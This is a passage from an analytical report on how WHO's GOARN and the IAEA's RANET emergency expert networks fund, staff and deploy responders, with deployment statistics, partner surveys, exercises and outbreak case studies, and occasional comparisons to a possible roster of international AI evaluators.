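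This is an odd gap for a network that sends people to epidemics. The employer's policy or the expert's own money has to cover one of the most obvious risks. In the 2018 Ebola outbreak, Norway contributed medical evacuation in kind, so the responders had more than the standard insurance. WHO may have improved the terms since then, but before releasing anyone, an employer would still want to know whether its own policy applied in an outbreak zone.

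RANET leaves payment more open to negotiation. The manual applies Article 7 of the Assistance Convention, under which a state can help for free or ask for full or partial reimbursement, but must give its terms in the offer. In the sample plan, three states charge nothing, while the fourth asks for full or partial repayment for any specialised hospital treatment it provides. State E supplies hotels, local transport, interpreters and a workroom for free.

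The IAEA may pay to mobilise and deploy the mission, as it does in the sample. If it cannot pay in time, the states can pay first and may be reimbursed later. This rule helps a team deploy quickly, because it need not wait for the agency's budget office, but the assisting state risks being reimbursed late or not at all.

Assisting states must insure their people and equipment or accept the financial liability themselves, and the IAEA accepts none. The sample plan refers claims for compensation to Article 10 of the Convention. RANET can rely on the Convention's terms because governments have already agreed to them. AI inspectors have no equivalent treaty, so an organiser would have to write its own rules on, for example, who pays if an evaluator damages a developer's systems or leaks a trade secret.

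### Time to arrival

Neither network's procedures or mission terms give a measured time from request to arrival. The RANET manual has deadlines for the reports that follow a mission, but its only guidance on how quickly the parties should agree on the plan is "in a timely manner".

The closest thing to a timetable is the fictional sample plan. In it, State E asks for help on 29 March 2017. The IAEA and the four assisting states sign the plan that day, and State E signs the next. The plan takes effect on 31 March. The field teams arrive on 3 April, five days after the request, and start work the next day. Five days may reflect what IAEA staff think is achievable, but the dates are invented and not entirely consistent. Five of the six signatures are dated the day before the plan was supposedly prepared, and State C had offered to arrive on 2 April, a day before the teams arrive.

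The sample also shows that results can come long after a team arrives. The teams leave on 11 April, and on 12 April, two weeks after the request, the laboratories measure the radioactive material in the samples and estimate doses from the blood. Evaluators who reached an AI developer within days might similarly need much longer to test a model properly.

In the 2018 Ebola outbreak, WHO issued its call three days after the ministry's notification and eight days after the provincial report. These dates cover only the first part of the process. The remaining time would depend on how fast people could be selected, insured and flown in, and some delays are outside the network's control. *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how border closures hampered the network's work.

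WHO and the IAEA probably have most of the missing dates, since both record requests and offers online and write a report after each mission. If they published the intervals between request, selection, departure and arrival, readers could see whether finding people, getting them approved or moving them takes longest. An AI roster could record those dates from its first exercise.

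## Activity records: how often help was requested and delivered

GOARN supports seven or eight emergency operations in an average year, while the IAEA sends one or two assistance missions. GOARN's operations are also much larger. These figures come from the two agencies' own records, which are good evidence of how many people went and where, but much weaker evidence of how much help countries needed, because a count of deployments leaves out unmet requests.

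### GOARN's totals

By 2013 GOARN had carried out 137 missions in 79 countries and territories, with 1,471 deployments and 31,629 days of work in the field. *Twenty-four years of response* (Salmon and Effler, 2025) reports totals of 184 operations in 118 countries and territories, 3,635 deployments and about 121,000 days by the end of 2024. The differences are 47 operations, 2,164 deployments and about 89,000 days over the roughly eleven years in between.

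| | Up to 2013 | Added by the end of 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions or operations | 137 | 47 | 184 |
| Deployments | 1,471 | 2,164 | 3,635 |
| Days in the field | 31,629 | about 89,400 | about 121,000 |
| Average length of a deployment | 21.5 days | 41 days | 33 days |
| Deployments per operation | 11 | 46 | 20 |
| Average number of people in the field at once | about 6 | about 22 | about 13 |

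The average deployment has almost doubled in length, from 21.5 days to 41. The average across all deployments to date has risen less, to 33 days, because it includes the short early missions. The change matters most to employers, who now give up about twice as many working days for each person they lend as they did in the network's early years.

A typical employer gives up an expert for less than the average time, though, because a few people stay for a very long time. The deployments that Salmon and Effler studied in detail had a median length of 27 days, and half lasted between 16 and 42 days. The longest, by an expert in Papua New Guinea during the COVID-19 pandemic, lasted 191 days.

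The average operation also seems to have grown, from 11 deployments to 46. Most of that growth probably comes from the Ebola epidemic in West Africa and COVID-19. But WHO reported missions in the earlier total and operations in the later one, and it may have changed how it groups deployments. Days in the field do not depend on the grouping, so they are a safer measure of the network's growth.

By that measure, GOARN is still fairly small. Since 2013 it has had an average of about 22 people in the field at a time, from a network that now has more than 310 partners. A permanent staff of a few dozen could supply the same number of days, but it could not cope with the largest emergencies and would not have the same range of specialists.

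Salmon and Effler write that GOARN has deployed 3,635 "experts", but this is almost certainly the number of deployments rather than people. In their detailed data, 349 people made 408 deployments, yet one table lists 408 as the number of individuals. If repeat deployments were equally common in the rest of the world, 3,635 deployments would mean about 3,100 different people. The true number is probably lower, because the detailed data leave out deployments that some of the same people made elsewhere.

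### A few emergencies take most of the people

The detailed data cover WHO's Western Pacific region, which includes Australia, China, Japan and the Pacific islands. Salmon and Effler, whose affiliations include WHO's office for the region, took the records from GOARN's Knowledge Platform. They analysed every recorded deployment to, from or within the region between April 2000 and December 2024.

They list 18 operations in the region itself. Fourteen of these used fewer than ten people, and the median was between four and five. The other four took about 80% of the 292 deployments:

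- SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) in 2003, with 78;
- avian influenza in Vietnam in 2004, with 30;
- a disaster and conflict response in the Philippines in 2013, with 37;
- COVID-19, with 88.

The network usually has to find a handful of people with the right specialty, such as the four who went to New Caledonia in 2009 when the dangerous bacterium *Vibrio vulnificus* was infecting people there. Occasionally it has to find dozens, more than any one partner is likely to spare. The average of 16 deployments per operation is a poor guide to either task.

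Demand for AI evaluators could be just as uneven. Most requests might each concern a single model, until an international agreement required checks at many developers in the same month. A roster sized for an average year would be far too small when governments most needed it.

The regional data also contain some evidence that partners send fewer people elsewhere when an outbreak affects their own countries. Western Pacific partners sent 54 people to other regions for the West African Ebola epidemic. For COVID-19, which affected their own countries too, they sent three, while 39 people deployed within the region. Closed borders would also have kept people at home, so a lack of people to spare does not explain the whole difference.

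### Who supplies the experts

Sixty-four partners supplied the 408 deployments, but five of them supplied 157, or 38%. WHO's regional office sent 39 people, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) 38, and an Australian network of applied epidemiologists 30. Japan's National Institute of Infectious Diseases sent 26 and GOARN's secretariat 24.

Two of these five suppliers are part of WHO. Three other WHO offices sent a few people each, which brings WHO's share to 69 deployments, or about one in six. The Philippines appears as the joint third-largest national source, but all 39 of its deployments came from WHO's office in Manila. GOARN's totals therefore overstate the number of people lent by outside institutions, and someone planning a roster should not count on partners for the whole total.

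At the other end of the list, 20 partners made one deployment each in almost 25 years, and some members have made none. Australia supplied more people than any other country, but only 13 of the 24 Australian institutions on the partner list at the end of 2024 appear among the suppliers. Some of the other 11 may have joined too recently to have had much chance, or may have sent people under another organisation's name. Still, the gap between the number registered and the number recorded as having sent anyone is large, even in the country with the best record in the region.

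Field experience is concentrated in a similar way. Forty people went more than once and made 99 of the 408 deployments, and one person went six times. WHO benefits from people who already know its procedures. But if several of them retired or changed jobs in the same year, the network would lose much more experience than its membership total would suggest.

Half of the deployments, 204, were for epidemiology and surveillance. Laboratory work came next with 53, followed by smaller numbers for logistics, coordination and communicating risks to the public. Salmon and Effler call epidemiology the "most requested" expertise, but they counted the people sent. If WHO had asked for 50 logisticians and partners had found five, only the five would be in the data. Countries may well have wanted epidemiologists most, but GOARN's partners have also had plenty of them since the network began, so supply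 could explain part of the pattern.

Because a few organisations supply many of the people, decisions by one or two of them could have a large effect. Salmon and Effler's totals end in December 2024, before the United States left WHO and WHO cut its budget, but they give an idea of how exposed the region was to such decisions. The CDC supplied 38 of the 182 deployments from other regions, or about a fifth. Together, the CDC and WHO's own offices supplied about a quarter of all 408 deployments.

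GOARN's actual losses may be smaller than these shares. Other partners may have replaced some of the people, and American universities and aid groups could in principle stay in the network, because it enrols institutions rather than countries. Government agencies are less dependable because a new government can order them to stop cooperating. An AI roster that drew most of its evaluators from one or two national institutes would have the same weakness, even if it had many other members.

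### The IAEA's figures by year

The IAEA has published yearly figures for four parts of its emergency work. The first figure counts events, meaning anything involving, or suspected of involving, ionising radiation that the agency learns about from national authorities, earthquake alerts or the media. The second counts the events that led to contact between its Incident and Emergency Centre and member states. The third counts the few events in which the agency made an "offer of good offices", which means telling a state that it is available to provide or arrange help if asked. The fourth counts assistance missions.

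The IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*, a chapter of its annual report for 2019, charts all four from 2005. The chapter of the same name in the report for 2020 adds a year.

| Year | Events recorded | Events with state interaction | Offers of good offices | Assistance missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 170 | 22 | 9 | 1 |
| 2006 | 168 | 29 | 9 | 1 |
| 2007 | 140 | 24 | 5 | 1 |
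| 2008 | 183 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 2009 | 211 | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| 2010 | 148 | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| 2011 | 105 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 2012 | 219 | 34 | 17 | 3 |
| 2013 | 219 | 51 | 18 | 2 |
| 2014 | 240 | 39 | 17 | 2 |
| 2015 | 264 | 29 | 6 | 0 |
| 2016 | 234 | 31 | 9 | 1 |
| 2017 | 206 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| 2018 | 313 | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| 2019 | 245 | 56 | 4 | 3 |
| 2020 | 177 | 54 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3,242** | **540** | **125** | **23** |

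The IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Centre*, a summary of the centre's first 15 years, gives the same totals for events and interactions up to 2019.

The agency sent 23 missions in 16 years and never more than three in one year. About one event in six led to any contact with a state, and fewer than one in a hundred led to a mission. The 2019 chart labels the cases with contact as events with a "response", while the 2020 chart labels them "interactions" and gives identical figures for the earlier years. Some of the 486 cases in the 2019 chart may have been little more than an exchange of messages.

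The number of events is not a good measure of how serious a year was, because a major accident and a false alarm each count as one event. The lowest figure in the table is for 2011, the year of the Fukushima Daiichi accident.

Offers of good offices are hard to interpret too. The IAEA made 52 of its 125 offers from 2012 to 2014. Ten of the 18 offers in 2013 followed earthquakes or tsunamis, according to the IAEA's report for that year. A nuclear plant can come through an earthquake undamaged, and the government then has no reason to accept. So an offer that doesn't lead to a mission doesn't necessarily mean that a state turned down help it needed.

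Contacts with states roughly doubled in the last three years of the table, from an average of 28 a year to 57, but missions did not increase with them. There were five missions in those three years, compared with 18 in the previous 13.

The later figures are less complete. The IAEA recorded 178 events in 2024, but its annual report for that year gives no number for offers or missions. The report describes the events as incidents "reported by Member States", but the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) says the total includes events the agency learned about from earthquake alerts and the media.

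States themselves probably report far fewer events. In the twelve months to June 2025, they communicated 35 through the agency's emergency website, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). That is about a fifth of the 2024 total, although the two periods only partly overlap and states may also report events in other ways. For estimating how often states might ask for help, 35 is a more realistic starting point than 178.

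### Which missions used RANET

The yearly counts of IAEA assistance missions do not separate RANET missions from those on which the agency sent its own staff, almost 200 of whom were certified as emergency responders in 2019. The connection with RANET is clear for a few missions, including the one to Honduras in 2010 with a Mexican team, the one to Lebanon in 2020, and help for Liberia in 2024 after an incident at a large medical facility.

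The Lebanese mission illustrates what one entry in the table can involve. After the explosion in Beirut's port in August 2020, Lebanon asked the IAEA to check whether radiation levels had risen. The agency ran the mission through RANET, but half of the eight-person team were its own staff. The other four were experts from Denmark and France. Laboratories in France and Switzerland helped remotely by analysing samples that the Lebanese authorities had collected.

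The IAEA also reports some large activities separately. In 2024 its staff made 86 rotations through Ukraine's nuclear sites, which would far exceed the other figures if each counted as an assistance mission. The mission counts may also omit loans and gifts of equipment. The IAEA is revising the RANET manual partly because of recent requests for equipment, so this work may be growing without adding to the mission counts.

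A typical RANET member rarely takes part in a real mission. If every mission used capabilities from three states, as the one to Lebanon did, then at 1.4 missions a year each of the 43 states now registered would take part about once in ten years. Most of a field team's members could change between missions. States that lend popular capabilities will go more often, which leaves the others with even less experience.

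If governments seldom called on a roster of AI inspectors, its members would have to keep their skills current through exercises or through similar work for their usual employers. A finance ministry might also question whether to keep funding the roster after five years of little use.

### What the counts leave out

To judge how well a roster meets demand, one would want to know how many experts countries requested, how many the members offered, how many the host accepted and how many arrived. For GOARN, the published totals give only the number who arrived, so they don't distinguish requests that partners filled partly from those they filled completely.

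The IAEA's table lists the agency's offers to a state in difficulty, not offers of teams from RANET members, so it cannot show how many members responded to a request. The table also has no column for requests. Dividing missions by offers does not give a success rate, because some missions may have followed a request without any earlier offer.

Other needs never become requests. A hospital may not realise that a radioactive source is missing, or a government may keep quiet about an outbreak to protect its trade and tourism. Salmon and Effler did not systematically record the political and logistical constraints on deployments. They also warn that the records may be less complete for the early years and may miss informal help.

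The counts also do not measure whether the help worked. Salmon and Effler acknowledge that they did not assess the direct impact of deployments, yet they conclude that the network "has proven highly effective", citing the number, variety and growth of deployments and the rise in partners. This evidence does not support their conclusion, because a network could send more people every year and still send them too late, or send people whom the health ministry could not use. Growth does suggest that WHO and the host countries found the experts useful enough to keep accepting them, but it does not show that outbreaks ended sooner.

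The benefit of a single mission can be easier to see. The team in Lebanon found only natural background radiation, as the Lebanese authorities already had. Bilal Nsouli, who directed the country's atomic energy commission, said the mission was important for reassuring the public. It was valuable because outsiders repeated a measurement that people might not have trusted. A government whose own institute had declared an AI model safe might want evaluators from abroad for the same reason, even if they found nothing new.

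### Why the IAEA sends fewer people

GOARN deploys more people than the IAEA because it supports about five times as many operations a year as the IAEA sends missions, and because each operation uses more people. GOARN averages 20 deployments per operation. The Lebanese mission had four experts from member states, and the fictional mission in the RANET manual has 15. If all the IAEA's missions had been as large as the fictional one, they would have used about 22 outside experts a year, compared with GOARN's 147.

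The difference in size is easier to explain. An outbreak can spread to new districts and last for months, and the response needs people to trace contacts, run laboratories and treat patients. Many radiological emergencies stay in one place. Once a team has found a lost source and put it in a shielded container, most of the danger is over, although people who received a high dose may need long treatment.

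It is less obvious why the IAEA sends so few missions, since it records about 200 events a year. Serious radiological emergencies are probably much rarer than serious outbreaks, but this can't be confirmed from the yearly counts, which aren't broken down by severity.

A shortage of helpers probably does not explain the low number of missions. By June 2001, before RANET existed, the IAEA had coordinated 26 assistance missions. If that count began when the Assistance Convention entered into force in 1987, the agency was sending nearly two a year. Between 2005 and 2020 it sent 1.4 a year, although RANET grew from nothing to about 35 states. If a lack of registered teams had been limiting missions, the number should have risen as states joined. The definition of a mission may have changed, and with numbers this small a few extra missions would alter the average. Still, this is reasonable evidence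 that the number of missions depends mainly on how often states ask for help.

States might ask for help less often because they are reluctant to admit to a radiological accident, particularly one caused by their own carelessness. There were only 23 missions for 125 offers of good offices, which could reflect this reluctance, but many offers followed natural disasters that may have damaged nothing nuclear. Excluding the three years with the most offers, there were 73 offers and 16 missions, still only about one mission for every five offers. Reluctance may explain some of this gap, but so may emergencies that turned out to be minor, and it isn't possible to tell from the figures how much each contributed.

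States can also get help directly from another government, and a country that has lost a radioactive source may prefer to call a neighbour it trusts rather than an international agency. GOARN's figures also leave out direct help, so it would explain the gap only if it were more common in nuclear emergencies than in outbreaks. This remains a guess without a count of such arrangements in either field.

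There is better evidence that remote work explains some of the gap. RANET members can help from home, and the IAEA was in contact with states about an average of 34 events a year while sending one or two missions. Some of those contacts probably gave a government the advice it needed. GOARN's experts have worked in person much more. Salmon and Effler mention only one expert who gave remote support in their region during the pandemic. Counting people who travelled therefore captures most of GOARN's work but misses a larger share of the work of the IAEA and RANET.

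AI work could resemble either network. Evaluators who can test a model over a secure connection may never need to travel, and a few requests a year might occupy only small teams. Checking dozens of data centres after a new international agreement would be more like responding to an epidemic, with many people in the field for weeks or months.

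## Surveys and exercises: how ready the registered partners are

In a July 2022 survey of GOARN partners in Asia and the Pacific, 40% of respondents said they could send someone immediately. Deployment records cannot provide this figure because they leave out partners that were ready but never asked. The evidence for RANET comes mainly from exercises, which have shown which kinds of help were missing and that teams from several countries can work together, but not how many teams would be free on a given day.

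### The 2022 survey of GOARN partners

Parry, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Outbreak response capacity of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*, studied WHO's South-East Asia and Western Pacific regions, which had 85 of the network's 270 partners. They first held two online discussions with 66 people from Western Pacific partners and used the concerns raised there to write an online questionnaire. They sent it to the focal point at each of the 85 institutions and gave them three weeks to answer. Forty-seven responded, 17 of the 22 in South-East Asia but only 30 of the 63 in the Western Pacific.

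The table's last two columns show what each share would be if none, or all, of the 38 institutions that did not answer were in the same position.

| | Number | Share of the 47 that answered | Share of all 85 if no others | Share of all 85 if all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had deployed someone through GOARN | 21 | 45% | 25% | 69% |
| Ready to deploy at once | 19 | 40% | 22% | 67% |
| Had staff or members in GOARN training | 17 | 36% | 20% | 65% |
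| Had no arrangement that helped staff to go | 14 | 30% | 16% | 61% |
| Interested in remote deployment | 31 | 66% | 36% | 81% |

So if the answers were accurate, the readiness rate was between 22% and 67%. The lower part of that range is more likely, because a focal point who leaves a questionnaire unanswered for three weeks is probably also slow to answer a request for assistance, although some may have been too busy with COVID-19. An organiser who wanted 20 employers able to send someone at once would have to enrol about 50 at a readiness rate of 40%, and about 90 at 22%.

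Even 22% could be too high, because an institution counted as ready if its focal point said it could deploy immediately when asked, without naming a person or showing that her director had agreed to release her. Focal points also had a reason to make a good impression, since one of the researchers, Sharon Salmon, was the officer for GOARN in WHO's Western Pacific office. But each institution gave only one answer, and some focal points may not have known about past deployments or about colleagues who could go.

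The partners' record during the pandemic is a partial check on what they said. *Beyond deployments* (Salmon, Christopherson and Williams, 2024) reports that 16 partners based in the Western Pacific supplied experts for missions in the region between January 2020 and May 2023. That is about a quarter of the 63 partners there in 2022. Some of the others were probably ready but never had an expert who matched a request, so this is not a readiness rate, but it is a reason to lean towards the lower estimates.

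Readiness also varied by skill. Of the 27 institutions with laboratory expertise, 11 said they could take part in deployments, six said they could not and ten were unsure. Of the 29 that did surveillance and risk assessment, 16 said yes, two said no and 11 were unsure. Only two institutions offered logistics, though both said they could deploy.

The "unsure" answers are the easiest part of the problem to fix. A focal point who doesn't know whether her institute could lend a virologist will have to find out during the outbreak, when the director may be hard to reach. WHO could ask partners to settle the question before an outbreak. Some would find the answer is no, but WHO would then know not to rely on them.

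### What keeps experts at home

Thirty of the 47 partners gave international outbreak response as a reason for taking part in GOARN, but only 21 had ever sent anyone. Partners named slow internal approval, contracts, money and staffing rules as obstacles to deployment. They also mentioned domestic outbreaks, routine work, family commitments and missions that lasted too long. Parry and colleagues do not report how many institutions named each one, so the obstacles cannot be ranked.

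Eighteen institutions reported continuing a deployed expert's pay, 17 giving her leave and nine bringing in someone to do her work. GOARN's terms leave the salary to the employer, so one would expect nearly every partner to have arranged to continue it. Only 18 reported doing so, which suggests that many joined without working out how they would meet the network's basic terms. At institutions that don't replace the absent expert, her colleagues have to do her work for a month or two, which gives her manager a good reason to refuse to release her.

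Government institutes report a more basic problem, a lack of people. The International Association of National Public Health Institutes (IANPHI) surveyed its members from October 2024, and 60 of 127 responded. Its *Role of NPHIs in Health Emergencies* (2025) reports that 30 of 56 institutes cited a lack of staff to deploy as an obstacle to expanding their response to domestic emergencies. In high-income countries, whose institutes were more likely to use GOARN, 15 of 20 cited this obstacle. An institute short of staff for its own emergencies will have few people to lend when an outbreak crosses borders.

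IANPHI's figures also show that more institutes say they would respond to emergencies than have sent people to one. Of 58 institutes, 40 said they would respond to an infectious disease emergency internationally, and 56 said they would respond to one in their region. But only 29 had sent anyone to a regional or international emergency since 2014, half of them through GOARN. Some may never have received a suitable request, and some may have counted laboratory work at home as a response. Even so, planners should be cautious about assuming that an institute that says it would respond can send someone.

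Experts who are free to deploy may still have trouble fitting in when they arrive. Of the 16 institutes that had received foreign staff in an emergency, 15 reported difficulty integrating them. The most common difficulty, reported by nine institutes, was understanding the host organisation's processes and responsibilities. Only four said that the visitors lacked the right skills or experience. Fewer than half of all the institutes surveyed trained people before sending them abroad. AI evaluators would probably have similar trouble in an unfamiliar laboratory, where they might know how to test a model but not whom to ask for access to it.

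South Korea's three GOARN partners are willing to send experts, but *Opportunities and aspirations* (Kim and Tak, 2025) reports that none had deployed anyone through the network in 15 years, though at least one of them, the National Medical Center, joined only after 2020. The partners submitted two offers for an outbreak of Sudan virus disease in Uganda in 2022, but neither led to a deployment. Kim and Tak, who work for Korea's disease control agency, do not explain why.

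The agency took part in the network in other ways, such as sending an officer to a five-day outbreak exercise in Brazzaville in 2018. The officer later used the training in Korea's response to COVID-19. More of Parry and colleagues' respondents also took part in GOARN for the training than for the deployments. A partner like this can gain a good deal from the network, and improve its own country's defences, without ever providing experts for deployments abroad.

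Kim and Tak now want simpler administrative procedures and a roster of qualified experts within the agency. Surprisingly, the agency has long belonged to a standby network but still needs to draw up its own list of people to send. GOARN requires only focal points from its partners, though, and if an AI roster enrolled institutions on the same terms, some of them would probably lack such a list too.

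### The remedies partners proposed

The partners in the 2022 survey suggested subsidies, remote work, and pairing less experienced staff with people who had deployed before. Remote deployment would help experts with families or short gaps in their schedules. But the 31 institutions interested in it had not committed anyone, and a person at home can't collect samples or train nurses on a ward. Pairing would enlarge the pool in the long run, but in the first emergency novices would take up places on the team, and each would need an experienced colleague when such people are in short supply.

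Australia has tried one remedy. During the pandemic, countries asked for people for longer than the usual four to eight weeks, and some Australian experts could not afford to go. The Indo-Pacific Centre for Health Security, part of Australia's foreign ministry, supplemented their income so that they could. Salmon and colleagues, who worked for the centre, describe the arrangement as unique among GOARN's partners. They do not say how many extra deployments it paid for or what each one cost, which another government would need to know before copying it.

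### How much depends on WHO

Ready partners are of little use to GOARN unless WHO has the staff to call on them. WHO also provides much of the network's money. An external review by Sondorp, Ansell and colleagues, which the network's steering committee commissioned, examined the network's relationship with WHO in 2011. Most of the partners the reviewers approached saw WHO as the dominant partner, and most thought the balance between integration into WHO and independence was about right. The reviewers judged GOARN a capable and effective way to deploy experts quickly in its first nine years. Three of them, Ansell, Sondorp and Stevens, discussed the network's independence again in a 2012 article.

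The partners' approval is believable, since an institute that wants to help abroad would usually rather not arrange the flights and contracts itself. But they gave it when WHO was stronger, before the United States left and the budget was cut.

The central office also depends on its members. Korea's disease control agency lent an employee to WHO's Operational Support Team for a year in 2019, where the work included screening candidates for deployment. Australia has paid for GOARN officers in two of WHO's regional offices. The one in the Western Pacific helped bring in 21 new partners after February 2020, nine of them Australian. So members can keep a roster's central office running when its budget falls short, although the office may then do more for the countries that pay.

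### The Global Health Emergency Corps and Exercise Polaris

After COVID-19, WHO wanted closer links between national emergency staff and international networks such as GOARN, so it launched the Global Health Emergency Corps in May 2023. *Global Health Emergency Corps* (Dowell, 2025) defines the Corps as the experts who work on health emergencies in every country's ministries and agencies, together with the global system through which they coordinate. It is not a force that WHO can send. Andrew Lee told IANPHI's *Session Global Health Emergency Corps Survey* that it was a platform for collaboration, not an outside task force parachuted into countries. The Corps may help countries find and organise their experts, but a count of its members would include many people GOARN already counts.

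WHO tested the Corps in April 2025 with Exercise Polaris, in which a fictional virus spread after an expedition dug up a frozen mammoth. According to Dowell's slides, 17 countries and more than 300 people took part. The objectives were to practise sharing information, to make countries more aware of the extra staff and expertise available to them, to practise calling on that help, and to encourage leaders to make decisions together. None of these objectives required counting how many experts could leave or how many days they would need to do so.

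In a news release from WHO (2025), Mike Ryan, who led its emergencies programme, called the exercise a sign that "we are collectively more ready than we were". He may well be right about coordination, since officials who have worked through a crisis together will know whom to call. But the exercise provided little evidence that the supply of experts has improved.

The second exercise, on 22 and 23 April 2026, came closer to testing supply. WHO's *Practicing today for tomorrow's emergencies* (2026) reports that 26 countries and territories and about 600 experts took part. The scenario was an outbreak of a new bacterium in 27 countries, a severe case of simultaneous demand. Malaysia's team had to manage simulated shortages of clinical and laboratory staff. *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026), from PAHO, WHO's regional organisation for the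 Americas, reports that countries there looked for gaps in their workforce, called up their own reserves and then requested outside support.

To answer such requests, the organisers used a survey of what partner organisations could offer and matched it with countries' needs during the exercise. WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026) calls this a simulation of the matching. It is a useful test of the paperwork, and it could reveal shortages, for example if twenty countries wanted laboratory staff and only three partners had any. But no employer had to release anyone, so the test has the same weakness as the 2022 survey, which is that it depends on what partners say they have. WHO planned an after-action report, and the most useful figure it could contain is the share of requests that the partners' stated capacity would have met.

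### What the nuclear exercises found

The IAEA tests emergency arrangements through Convention Exercises, or ConvEx. The largest, ConvEx-3, takes place every three to five years and simulates a severe emergency. The fourth ConvEx-3, in 2013, built on a national exercise in Morocco, according to the evaluation report by Martincic, the lead evaluator. Fifty-eight states took part. It was the first ConvEx-3 in which the IAEA could evaluate the response to a severe radiological emergency that began with a nuclear security event, such as a deliberate release.

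That exercise and the 2016 questionnaire to members led the IAEA to extend RANET's list in 2018. It added radiation mapping, as well as capabilities that would let members help whatever the cause of an emergency. The Moroccan scenario probably contributed to the second addition, because a team trained only for accidents might not know how to work at a crime scene. Both additions concern the kinds of help on the list, not how many members could have supplied the help already there.

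The most recent ConvEx-3 exercise, held on 24 and 25 June 2025, simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear plant. It lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries. Expert teams from seven countries (Bulgaria, Canada, France, Lithuania, Moldova, Sweden and the United States) worked together under RANET to measure radiation from the air and on the ground (IAEA, *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident*, 2025). This is good evidence that teams from different countries can travel with their equipment and combine their work.

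A readiness rate can't be calculated from this turnout. Even if all seven countries were registered members, they would be about a sixth of the network, but the IAEA's account omits how many states it asked for a team and how long the teams took to arrive. The IAEA published the account on the closing day, before it had collected the participants' feedback. Eight countries and the IAEA sent field teams to an earlier, smaller exercise in Romania, so the number is fairly stable, but that may only reflect how many teams an exercise needs.

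In March 2026 eight countries practised as a RANET joint assistance team in Fukushima. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Capacity Building Centre's Workshop on Communication with the Public* (2026) describes five days of lectures and fieldwork, in which participants monitored radiation and used the results to recommend how to protect the public. The stated aim was training, so the workshop should not be read as a measure of readiness, but attendance suggests how experience is spread. France, Sweden and the United States sent experts both to Fukushima and to Romania nine months earlier, so only 12 countries supplied the assistance teams for the two events. RANET had 43 members in February 2026, the same number as two years before.

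### What an announced exercise cannot show

The IAEA invited countries to the 2025 exercise in advance and told them the dates, the plant and the type of emergency. Advance notice gives the host government time to close airspace and book hotels, and helps keep the public from mistaking the drill for an accident. But the IAEA also says that countries must often deploy assistance within hours. An exercise announced weeks ahead can show that a team knows its job, but not that it could leave that quickly, because the team has had time to arrange flights, customs papers and cover for its usual work.

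Advance notice also affects who takes part. States choose whether to send a team to an exercise, and those with well-equipped teams are the most likely to volunteer. Their governments can release the experts easily because no real accident at home is keeping them busy. A 36-hour exercise also puts little strain on an employer, who might lend a specialist for two days but not for two months.

Failures in an announced exercise are therefore more informative than successes. If a team can't get its detectors through customs with two months' notice, it is unlikely to manage with two hours'. The Moroccan exercise did not measure a readiness rate, but it was still valuable because any capability missing from the list in a planned drill would have been missing in an emergency too.

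To test supply, WHO or the IAEA could contact every member without warning, ask for the names of people who could leave within 48 hours, and then send a few of them. This would take less staging than an exercise. The test would be cheaper for an AI roster, because evaluators who work remotely could start on a real model the same day without travelling.

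## Case reports: how the networks performed in particular emergencies

In the best-documented emergencies since 2000, experts were usually willing to go, but the request came late or not at all, or the host kept them waiting. But COVID-19 reached almost every country within a few months, so the specialists whom other countries wanted were busy at home.

### SARS in 2003

SARS, a new and often severe respiratory disease, was the first emergency in which several countries needed GOARN's help at once. On 21 February 2003 an infected doctor travelled from Guangdong province in China to a hotel in Hong Kong. Guests and visitors on his floor carried the virus into hospitals in Hong Kong, Vietnam and Singapore. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March.

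Help came soonest where the authorities wanted it. At about the time of the alert, teams from the network were already collecting information on patients in Vietnam and Hong Kong. But WHO did not get permission to visit Guangdong until 2 April, three weeks after the alert and almost six weeks after the doctor had left. GAO found that the Chinese authorities' initial lack of cooperation had delayed WHO's response. The disease and the network were the same in each place, which is good evidence that the lack of permission, rather than a shortage of experts, delayed the Guangdong team.

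GAO also mentioned limited resources for infectious disease control, so experts may have been scarce. Still, 56 of GOARN's 78 deployments for SARS came from outside the Western Pacific. Asia had by far the most cases, 7,782 by GAO's count. Toronto had a serious outbreak, but most institutes in Europe and the Americas had few patients and could spare staff.

A lot of help also bypassed the network. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *SARS*, the CDC sent 84 staff, including 52 epidemiologists, to 11 countries, some directly and some through WHO. The CDC alone therefore sent about as many people as GOARN sent to the region, though the two figures overlap. Other experts worked on the disease without travelling, through a WHO network of 11 laboratories in nine countries.

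Heymann and Rodier (2004), in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*, report that all known chains of transmission had ended within four months of the first alert, in an outbreak that affected 27 countries. The 78 deployments can explain only a small part of this, since local health workers must have done most of the patient isolation and contact tracing. Heymann and Rodier, who worked for WHO, concluded that weak surveillance in a single country can endanger all the others. The delay in Guangdong suggests that a roster can do little about weak surveillance until the government lets the roster's experts in.

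### Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2016

On 22 March 2014 a laboratory in Lyon confirmed Ebola in blood samples that the aid group Médecins Sans Frontières had sent from Guéckédou, in Guinea. WHO sent a team with diagnostic and protective equipment. By mid-April it was coordinating about 65 foreign experts in Guinea, according to *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, and the number doubled as the disease spread to Sierra Leone and Liberia.

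WHO then wound the operation down. By mid-May fewer people with Ebola were coming to clinics and treatment centres, and the outbreak seemed to be ending. But patient numbers can also fall because sick people are staying away. The epidemic grew through the summer, and WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, about twelve weeks after GOARN had scaled back.

The network eventually sent far more people. *Infection prevention and control of the Ebola outbreak in Liberia, 2014–2015* puts the total for West Africa at over 900 experts. This is reasonable evidence that the operation didn't end in May for lack of people, but it doesn't prove that partners could have supplied hundreds of experts that early. Employers may have become more willing to release staff once the epidemic was in the news every day.

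The global health scholar Adam Kamradt-Scott has partly defended WHO. He says that WHO had sent an average of only two to five experts to the centres of earlier Ebola outbreaks, and that 65 people in Guinea by mid-April was a large response by that standard. But that average is hard to reconcile with the outbreak in Uganda in 2000, when 120 people from GOARN's partners responded. It may count only people WHO itself sent. Either way, WHO already knew that an Ebola outbreak could need a large team.

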